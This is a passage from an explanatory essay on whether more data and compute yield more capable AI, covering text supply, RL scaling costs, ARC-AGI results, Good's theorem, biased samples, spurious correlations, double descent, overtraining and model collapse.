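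### How much human text is left?

The formula also assumes that D can keep growing. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that about 9 trillion words of high-quality training text existed, and that models would reach that limit around 2026. In 2024 Epoch AI raised its estimate to roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

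At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller stock of 9 trillion words (about 12 trillion tokens) would suit a model of 600 billion parameters, and training it would take only about twice the compute that Ord gives for GPT-4. The larger stock would suit a model of 15 trillion parameters and take about 1,350 times GPT-4's compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach that level a little over five years after GPT-4, in about 2028. Developers who train small models on more text per parameter will use up the stock sooner.

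They can also use the same text more than once. Understanding AI cites a finding that models can train on the same text up to four times with little loss of performance. If repeated text were as good as new text, four passes would quadruple the data and allow a model four times as large, which would use 16 times the compute. That is enough for two more years of growth if compute increases fourfold each year. Beyond four passes, repetition helps less and less, and according to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, extra compute eventually does more good in a larger model than in another pass.

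In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a developer could do with fixed data and unlimited compute. When they trained models on 200 million tokens, adding parameters and passes over the data eventually made the models worse, because the models fitted quirks of the sample. The team fixed this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as heavily as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with enough compute this would match an ordinary recipe using about five times as much text. But 200 million tokens is a tiny fraction of what a frontier model uses, so the gain may not hold at full scale. If it did, it would support about 27 times the compute, or less than two and a half years of growth.

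Other types of model don't necessarily need less text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time, do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's recipe prescribes.

Understanding AI argues that the real limit is knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding from another 180, because they mostly repeat what she knows. The article therefore expects AI to level off near the human level on many tasks, even if better methods end the shortage of text. This argument is strong for models that learn by imitating text, but weaker for models that learn from the results of their own attempts, as AlphaZero did. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated data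 may help AI get past the shortage fairly smoothly, though training on a model's own output can also do harm.

### Paying for reasoning

Models learn from attempts mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). A model tries a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in ordinary training on text had stalled by late 2024 and that RL took over as the source of progress.

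OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One showed the score rising with RL compute and the other with test-time compute. Ord measured the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Increasing test-time compute about 100-fold raised the score from 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33 to 66 per cent, so going from 20 to 80 would need about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3, the next model in the series, fits this estimate.

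Increasing RL still looked cheap because so little was spent on it at first. By Ord's rough figures, it added 1 per cent to the cost of training o1, so multiplying it by ten brought the total to 1.1 times the cost of the original training on text. Once RL costs as much as that original training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point. He concluded that the main option left was to increase test-time compute, which gives a model longer to solve a problem but doesn't make it more intelligent. The developer also has to pay for it again on every problem.

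Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning but disputes how long the resulting inference burden will last. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord was estimating slopes from a few points on an unmarked scale. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, though at much lower compute than o1 used. If that holds for frontier models, Ord is wrong, at least for RL, that better algorithms change only the constant and not the slope.

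The cost of achieving a given result also falls quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained to copy larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other use.

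Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's view that only the time allowed has grown. But Epoch AI's figures describe how fast an ability gets cheaper once some model has it. They don't show that the next ability will be affordable when it first appears. Ord's evidence for steep costs at the frontier still holds, though the exact factor of 10,000 doesn't deserve much weight.

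### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI-1, the first in a series meant to measure abilities that more data and computation might not improve. He argued that a model can do well on familiar kinds of task because it was trained on enough data, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns a new skill. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes with every puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use.

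For several years, scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose as models were scaled up. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, although GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent by reasoning at length on each puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much test-time compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his ten-year-old could solve one of the puzzles on which o3 had spent a vast amount of compute. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

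ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring penalises trial and error, so a system that takes ten times as many actions on a level as a capable human beginner scores (1/10)², or 1 per cent, for it. People solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1 per cent.

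The scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now reports scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

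| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own first article, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still an eightfold gain within months.

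The difference between the harnesses shows how much a model's score depends on keeping track of earlier work. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both. Sol had shown the same pattern in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such settings fair if they weren't made for the test and every customer can use them.

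Astra's score in the Standard harness also rose with more thinking, from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, while the cost of the whole run fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. One would expect a higher cost from Ord's charts. Thinking longer about each move may have saved money by avoiding many bad moves.

Some of Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may come from training on similar games, since Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two rivals and improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

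Even so, the results show that a language model can work out unfamiliar rules for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

The evidence better supports the claim that scale alone is not enough. Training larger models on more text barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 in four years, and the big gains came after developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better ways to retain earlier work. A defender of scale can reply that these methods also use a great deal of compute and were built on large models. Scale and methods both changed from one model to the next, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

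Small models give some idea of what a good method can do without scale. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after about four hours on a single chip. But its makers designed it around coloured grids, and it scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The large models cost far more but can also write software and prove theorems. These results most plausibly mean that more compute improves performance in steps, each of which begins when somebody finds a method that can use more of it.

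So far people have found most of those methods. ARC Prize says that Astra's success doesn't make it a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

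## How can more data lead to worse conclusions?

According to the scaling laws, extra training text helps less and less but never does harm. Some critics of the second premise make the stronger claim that more data can lead a reasoner to a worse conclusion. They have to answer Good's own theorem, proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision.

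*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. She could work out its chances of winning from a single fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, both probabilities are correct, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good replied that acting on more evidence does at least as well on average as acting on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

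### Why free evidence should never hurt

Suppose the bettor can stake £10 on Eclipse at even money or stay out. She gives Eclipse a 40 per cent chance of winning, so a bet would lose her £2 on average, and she stays out. Now suppose she can find out for free whether the champion jockey will ride. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will. Eclipse has a 70 per cent chance of winning with him and a 10 per cent chance without him. If he rides, she will bet and expect to gain £4. If he doesn't, she will stay out and gain nothing. The news is therefore worth £2 to her before she looks.

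The news could never be worth less than nothing, because she is free to ignore it. If the choice of jockey only moved Eclipse's chance of winning between 45 and 35 per cent, she would not bet either way, so the news would be worth nothing.

The general proof uses the same idea. Without the evidence, she has to choose one act for every possible observation. With it, she can choose the best act for each observation separately, and the average of the best values is never below the best of the averages:

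Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ U(Aⱼ given Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × U(Aⱼ given Eₖ).

The E's are the possible observations, the A's are the acts she can choose, and U is how well she expects an act to turn out after a given observation. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever she observes.

This guarantee applies to her average result, calculated from her own probabilities. In the example, there is a 15 per cent chance that the champion rides and Eclipse still loses, in which case she is £10 worse off for having looked. Her probabilities may also be wrong. If the jockey makes no difference and Eclipse's real chance is always 40 per cent, she loses an average of £2 per bet, so the free news costs her £1 on average.

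For free evidence to help in practice, then, several things have to be true:

- Her probabilities for the evidence under each hypothesis are accurate.
- She updates by Bayes' theorem and then chooses the best act, and what she wants stays the same.
- Collecting and using the evidence costs nothing.
- Looking changes nothing that affects the outcome.
- She has one definite probability for each hypothesis.

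Good's proof requires all the conditions except the first, which turns an expected gain into a real one. Philosophers have found cases in which the required conditions fail. One example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* is a reader of a crime novel who would rather not learn who the villain is, even for free, because knowing would spoil the suspense.

Gathering information can also change how other people behave. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which neither player knows which of two situations they are in, and each earns 2. If the second player learns the situation and the first player knows that she has, he expects her to exploit her knowledge and makes a safer choice. She then earns at most 1.5, so she would do better to refuse the information.

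The last condition fails for people who can only give a range for a probability. Suppose a football fan hasn't heard last night's result and puts his team's chance of having won between 10 and 90 per cent. A friend tosses a fair coin and tells him only whether it "agrees" with the match, meaning heads and a win, or tails and no win. If it agrees, the coin landed heads exactly when the team won, so the fan's probability for heads goes from 50 per cent to between 10 and 90 per cent. If it disagrees, he ends up with the same range. If he judges every bet by its worst case, he would have accepted slightly better than even money on heads before the news but will refuse it afterwards.

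*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible theories of how to act on them. But according to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for an agent with such beliefs only if the agent has to act on it. An agent who can commit in advance to ignoring the information loses nothing by receiving it.

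These exceptions are real but fairly special. When people draw wrong conclusions from large data sets, they have usually misunderstood how the data arose or used a method that is far from Bayes' theorem.

### Biased samples

Opinion polls go wrong when the people who answer differ from the people who don't. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

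error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across that population between a person's answer and whether that answer gets into the data.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample. Let R be 1 for everyone in the data and 0 for everyone else. The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance of R and the answers, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and the answers multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

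Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small, typically around 0.00005 for a population the size of the US electorate. Without it, ρ can easily be a hundred times larger. Meng estimated about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey before the 2016 election. Suppose 1 per cent of the electorate, or 2.3 million people, say how they will vote, and the race is tied, so σ is 0.5. The size of the error is then

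0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of m people typically errs by about 0.5/√m, so it would match this accuracy with m = 1/(99 × 0.005²), or about 404 people. This is the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the biased one. By that measure, 2.3 million responses are worth about 400.

The behaviour behind this loss is quite ordinary. It would take only a response rate of 0.95 per cent among Trump's supporters and 1.05 per cent among everyone else. As long as the two rates keep that ratio, the poll will tend to show Trump on 47.5 per cent in a tied race, however many people answer. What changes with size is the margin of error that a pollster would report if she treated the sample as random:

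| Responses | Estimate (truth: 50%) | Usual 95% margin of error | Does the interval include the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 47.5% | ±5 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | ±1 point | No |
| 2.3 million | 47.5% | ±0.07 points | No |

The last row leads to a worse conclusion than the first, even though its estimate is no worse. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A pollster with 400 responses would say that the race was too close to call, while one with 2.3 million would be almost certain that Trump was behind.

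Size does help once the data cover most of the population. Meng compares a 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate to an administrative data set that covers 80 per cent of the population but isn't a random sample. By his formula, the administrative data are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the factor falls to 13, and for voters Meng no longer thinks the larger set is clearly safer. With 99 per cent coverage, even a somewhat biased sample gives almost no error, but *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that the bias is very hard to overcome in data that are big but not nearly complete.

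In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues tested the idea on three online surveys that asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the answers with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical size | Where the respondents came from | Error by mid-May 2021 |
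|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by postal address, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was less than 10. This roughly matches its 17-point error in the table, which would be typical of a random sample of about nine people.

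The official count also had errors, but even a 10 per cent error, the largest the team considered, could explain at most 10 of the 17 points. The organisers of the Facebook survey had said it was meant for comparing places and times, and that people should treat its overall estimates with caution. But its error grew over the months, so it also overstated the rise in vaccination. In March its ranking of the states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking (1 would mean the same order), although this improved to 0.78 by May.

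Analysts usually correct a biased sample by weighting it, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey had too few people without a degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its weights didn't correct for education. That can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey did weight for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues re-weighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender only, its estimate was just 2 points too high, while the Facebook estimate was 11 points too high at the time. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered at least as much as weighting. Leaving out the 21 people in the Axios-Ipsos wave who had no internet access of their own would have raised its estimate by half a point.

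A small sample doesn't guarantee quality either. The team examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

Even a modest reduction in ρ helps, because effective sample size depends on 1/ρ². Cutting ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half. But nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. Calculating it requires outside information, such as an election result, an official count or a small random sample of the same population. Meng advises giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests.

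### Chance patterns

A data set can grow by gaining observations, such as more patients, or variables, such as more measurements of each patient. These have opposite effects on the number of false patterns an analyst will find.

A set of 1,000 unrelated variables contains 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999/2). A standard test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly find a relationship in about one in 20 of them, or about 25,000 pairs. With 2,000 variables, about 100,000 pairs would appear related.

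More observations don't reduce the number of pairs that pass the test, because 5 per cent of them always pass, but they do make the chance correlations weaker. The strongest of the 499,500 correlations will probably be about 0.45 with 100 observations, which could easily be mistaken for an important discovery, and about 0.05 with 10,000, which few people would consider important.

*The paradox of big data* (Smith, 2020) reports computer simulations in which more data makes a pattern found by data mining more likely to be spurious. The argument is about adding variables, and it is sound for that case. Suppose 100 of the 499,500 pairs are truly related and all 100 pass the test. About 25,000 unrelated pairs also pass, so only about one in 250 of the pairs that pass is truly related. Smith recommends letting people who know the subject choose which relationships to test, instead of treating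 their expertise as an unwelcome constraint.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that a given pair is related are about 1 to 5,000. A related pair is 20 times as likely to pass as an unrelated one, so a pass improves the odds to 1 to 250. People are fooled when they skip this calculation and look only at the pass, forgetting how many pairs they tested.

Other remedies need no expert. The analyst can require stronger evidence when she tests more pairs. If she divides the 5 per cent threshold by 499,500, the number of pairs, the chance of any false discovery is at most 5 per cent. Only correlations above about 0.5 would then count with 100 observations, but the cutoff falls to about 0.05 with 10,000, so a strict test can still detect weak correlations if there are enough observations. She can also keep the 5 per cent threshold and use fresh data to retest the pairs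 that pass. About 1,250 of the 25,000 false correlations would pass a second test, and about 60 would pass a third.

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), Calude and Longo prove that every sufficiently large database must contain regular patterns simply because of its size. They were replying to the slogan that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and science no longer needs explanations. Their proof relies partly on Ramsey theory, which studies order that no arrangement can avoid. For example, if someone colours each of the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, there will always be three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, such as 2, 5 and 8. With only eight numbers, this can be avoided. Olivier applies the argument to forensic science and warns that a pattern found in a large enough data set may reflect the data set's size and have nothing to do with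 the case in court.

The theorem is correct, and it refutes the slogan as a general rule, since a pattern that had to occur somewhere is not evidence about the world. It matters less in practice, because it guarantees only that some pattern will occur, not which one or where. If a scientist names a pattern beforehand and then finds it, the theorem gives no reason to think that it arose by chance. The unavoidable patterns are also small compared with the data. With two colours, it takes nine numbers to guarantee three evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and 1,132 to guarantee six.

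Calude and Longo also conclude that most correlations are spurious, because correlations appear in random databases too. This would be true of real databases only if they were much like random ones. Most possible databases are random, but scientists measure a highly structured world, in which the same few causes affect many variables. The number of spurious correlations in a particular data set depends on what it contains, so a theorem about all possible databases cannot determine it.

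### Fitting noise

Extra information can also make predictions worse when every item is relevant and the sample is perfectly random. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review cases of what they call less-is-more effects, in which people or programs predict better with less information, computation and time. A typical heuristic, or rule of thumb, starts with the most reliable clue. If that clue favours one option, the rule selects that option and ignores everything else. Such rules are usually justified as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) dispute that this trade-off is necessary.

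Ignoring a relevant clue can improve a forecast when there are too few past cases to estimate the clue's weight well. Suppose a forecaster could add a clue whose true weight is typically about 0.1 in either direction, on a scale where the clue and the noise each have a variance of 1. If she ignores the clue, her average squared error rises by 0.1² = 0.01. If she estimates its weight from n past cases, the estimate picks up some of their noise, which raises her error by about 1/n. With 50 cases that is 0.02, so she does better without the clue, but with 200 cases it is 0.005, so she does better with it.

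More observations therefore remove this kind of less-is-more effect, and so does a better method. With 50 cases, a Bayesian who knew that such weights are usually about 0.1 would shrink the estimated weight to a third of its value, and her error would rise by only about 0.007. She would predict better than both the forecaster who ignores the clue and the one who takes the estimate at face value. Defenders of heuristics can reply that in real life nobody knows how large the weights usually are. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of a book on this research, adds that simple rules hold up well when circumstances change.

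Another heuristic makes use of ignorance. Suppose a student has to say which of two foreign cities, drawn from a list of 100, is larger. If she has heard of only one, she picks it and is right 80 per cent of the time, because large cities are better known. If she has heard of both, she relies on whatever else she knows and is right 60 per cent of the time. If she has heard of neither, she guesses. A student who has heard of all 100 cities scores 60 per cent, but one who has heard of 50 scores about 68 per cent. The student with more knowledge does worse only because the method ignores how often she has come across each name. She could catch up by recalling that as well.

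In machine learning, even adding more examples of the same kind can make predictions worse. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran studied one of the simplest methods in statistics, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other quantities. He kept the number of weights fixed and added training examples. The error on new examples first fell, then rose steeply as the number of training examples approached the number of weights, and then fell again, a pattern called sample-wise double descent.

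Standard formulas give the size of the effect. Say there are 1,000 weights whose squares add up to 1, the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The table shows the average squared error on new cases, excluding the noise that no method could predict. A forecaster who had no data and always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

| Training examples | Error, plain fit | Error with the best penalty on large weights |
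|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 900 | 2.37 | 0.43 |
| 1,100 | 2.53 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 900 examples, the plain fit is more than three times as bad as with 500 and more than twice as bad as with no data. When there are far fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the method picks the set with the smallest values. As the number of examples approaches 1,000, little choice is left. The weights have to match the noise in every example, which often takes very large positive and negative values that cancel out on the training examples but not on new cases. With many more examples than weights, no set of weights can match all the noise, and the noise averages out.

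*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) proves that the rise in error occurs under certain assumptions. Nakkiran and others have also seen it in deep neural networks. The rise can be worse if the true relationship isn't a weighted sum, because the systematic part of the error may then also grow with the number of examples.

The remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) reports that in linear problems of this kind the best penalty removes the rise in error, so every added example helps on average, as the last column of the table shows. Developers can find a good penalty by trying several and measuring the error on examples held back from training. The Stanford team that trained language models on a fixed amount of text also used regularisation.

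### What the harm depends on

Chance patterns and noise mislead people when their methods don't account for them. The data contain nothing false, and an analyst who keeps count of her tests or penalises large weights can use all of them safely. Both remedies are easy to automate and work better with more observations. A more capable machine should therefore make these errors less often than people do, so the errors are weak grounds for denying that more data gives more intelligence.

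Biased samples are harder to deal with because the defect is in the data. A good reasoner can avoid false confidence by admitting that she doesn't know who responded. Suppose a poll shows a tie, and the pollster knows only that one side's supporters were between 10 per cent less and 10 per cent more likely to answer than the other side's. The true figure could then be about 2.5 points higher or lower, and that range stays the same whether 2 million or 200 million people answer. Extra responses don't hurt her, as Good's theorem implies, but they soon stop helping. Thinking longer about the same responses wouldn't narrow the range, but a random sample of 10,000 people would cut it to about one point either way.

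Good's theorem also assumes that using the evidence takes no time or effort, which is never quite true. Someone has to think of the ways a large data set might be biased, and considering them all then takes a great deal of calculation. More compute helps with the calculation, but thinking of the right possibilities depends on knowing how the data came about. It also depends on knowing what causes what, which no amount of passive observation can establish alone.

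## Does more data ever make today's AI models worse?

A language model is far from the perfect Bayesian reasoner of Good's theorem. Training adjusts its parameters a little on every page, even useless ones. Extra data can therefore harm the model in ways the theorem rules out for a perfect Bayesian, and researchers have found several cases where it does.

### Duplicated and poor text

The web contains a lot of duplicated text. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues, mostly at Google, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. After they removed the duplicates, models trained on the remaining text needed fewer steps to reach the same or better accuracy, and they reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

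In 2022, Anthropic researchers tested the harm from repetition by repeating 0.1 per cent of a model's training text 100 times, so that copies made up a tenth of the text used in training and the rest was new. A model with 800 million parameters then did no better than one half its size. This is compatible with the finding that models can be trained on a whole data set up to four times with little loss in performance. A hundred passes over a small part of the data encourage memorising, which takes up capacity the model could have used for other things.

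Poor text does harm mainly by taking the place of better text. The DataComp-LM project (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens of web pages and kept about 4 trillion after removing duplicates and filtering for quality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on part of this text scored 64 per cent on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points more than the previous best model with openly available training data, while using 40 per cent less compute. Such filtering is now routine.

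### Training for too long

Training a small model on enough good text may also make it worse. Developers usually build a chatbot by pre-training a model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tuning it in a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same conversations.

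Before fine-tuning, the later copies were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

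Fine-tuning does damage because it moves the parameters away from the values that pre-training found. For a small move, the increase in loss on the original text is roughly

½ × (size of the move)² × curvature,

where curvature describes how sharply the loss rises in the direction of the move. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and found that it did more damage the longer a model had pre-trained. Eventually the extra damage outweighs what the model gained from the extra text.

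Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, mostly blame a different feature of long training runs: developers normally lower the learning rate, η, towards the end of pre-training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In simple cases, training stays stable only while the greatest curvature of the loss is below about 2/η, so halving η allows the curvature to double. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept η constant for most of the run, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when they began to lower it.

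Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate, η, also can't be the whole explanation. Springer's team also trained much smaller models for different lengths of time, lowering η to zero in every run, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile.

Better training methods reduce the problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took OLMo-2-1B after its training on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, using a method that steers the model towards regions of low curvature. Fine-tuning on mathematics then caused 31 per cent less forgetting than with the standard method, and compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter caused 40 per cent less. Each step takes about twice as much computation as usual, but because the phase is short, the method adds only about 1 per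 cent to the computation for the whole run.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from penalizing large parameter values more strongly. With either method, the model may look slightly worse before fine-tuning, so a developer who compares only pre-trained models could reject the one that would be better after fine-tuning.

The harm appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, which is 125 times the Chinchilla ratio. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, that model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. Some small commercial models come close to OLMo-1B's ratio. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The largest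 models are usually trained on far less text per parameter, so they are probably at less risk.

Training a small model for a very long time can also be the right choice. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave models of different sizes equal compute for training and equal compute for answering. On simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, solved 57.9 per cent. The best model trained near that ratio had 901 million parameters and solved 18.4 per cent. Fine-tuning weakened the case for long training but didn't reverse it.

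However, the comparison favors the small model. The answering budget allowed it 27 tries at each question and the large model about one, and a question counted as solved if any try was right. In practice, a person or program would still have to pick out the right answer.

### Training on AI-written text

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality that occurs when each generation of models trains on text written by the previous one. Suppose half of all sentences are about football and the other half are split evenly among 500 rare subjects, so that each rare subject accounts for one sentence in 1,000. The first model trains on 1,000 random sentences and then writes about each subject as often as it appeared in that sample.

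The chance that any given rare subject never comes up is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. The first model's training data will therefore include only about 316 of the 500, and the model will never write about the other 184. The second model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the first. Some of the 316 subjects will be missing from those sentences by chance, so the second model will never write about them either. Each later model can lose more subjects in the same way, and none can recover those already lost.

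The second column shows how many rare subjects remain, on average, when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In the third column, every model also trains on the original 1,000 sentences. In the fourth, a tenth of each new sample is fresh human text.

| Generation | Model output only | Original sentences kept | 10% fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 | 316 |
| 2 | 234 | 316 | 250 |
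| 5 | 134 | 316 | 189 |
| 10 | 79 | 316 | 170 |
| 20 | 44 | 316 | 165 |

When models are trained only on model output, football still takes up roughly half of the text after ten generations, so a casual reader might not notice that five-sixths of the rare subjects have disappeared. Developers often set a model to prefer its most probable words to get cleaner text, but this can speed up the loss.

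Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

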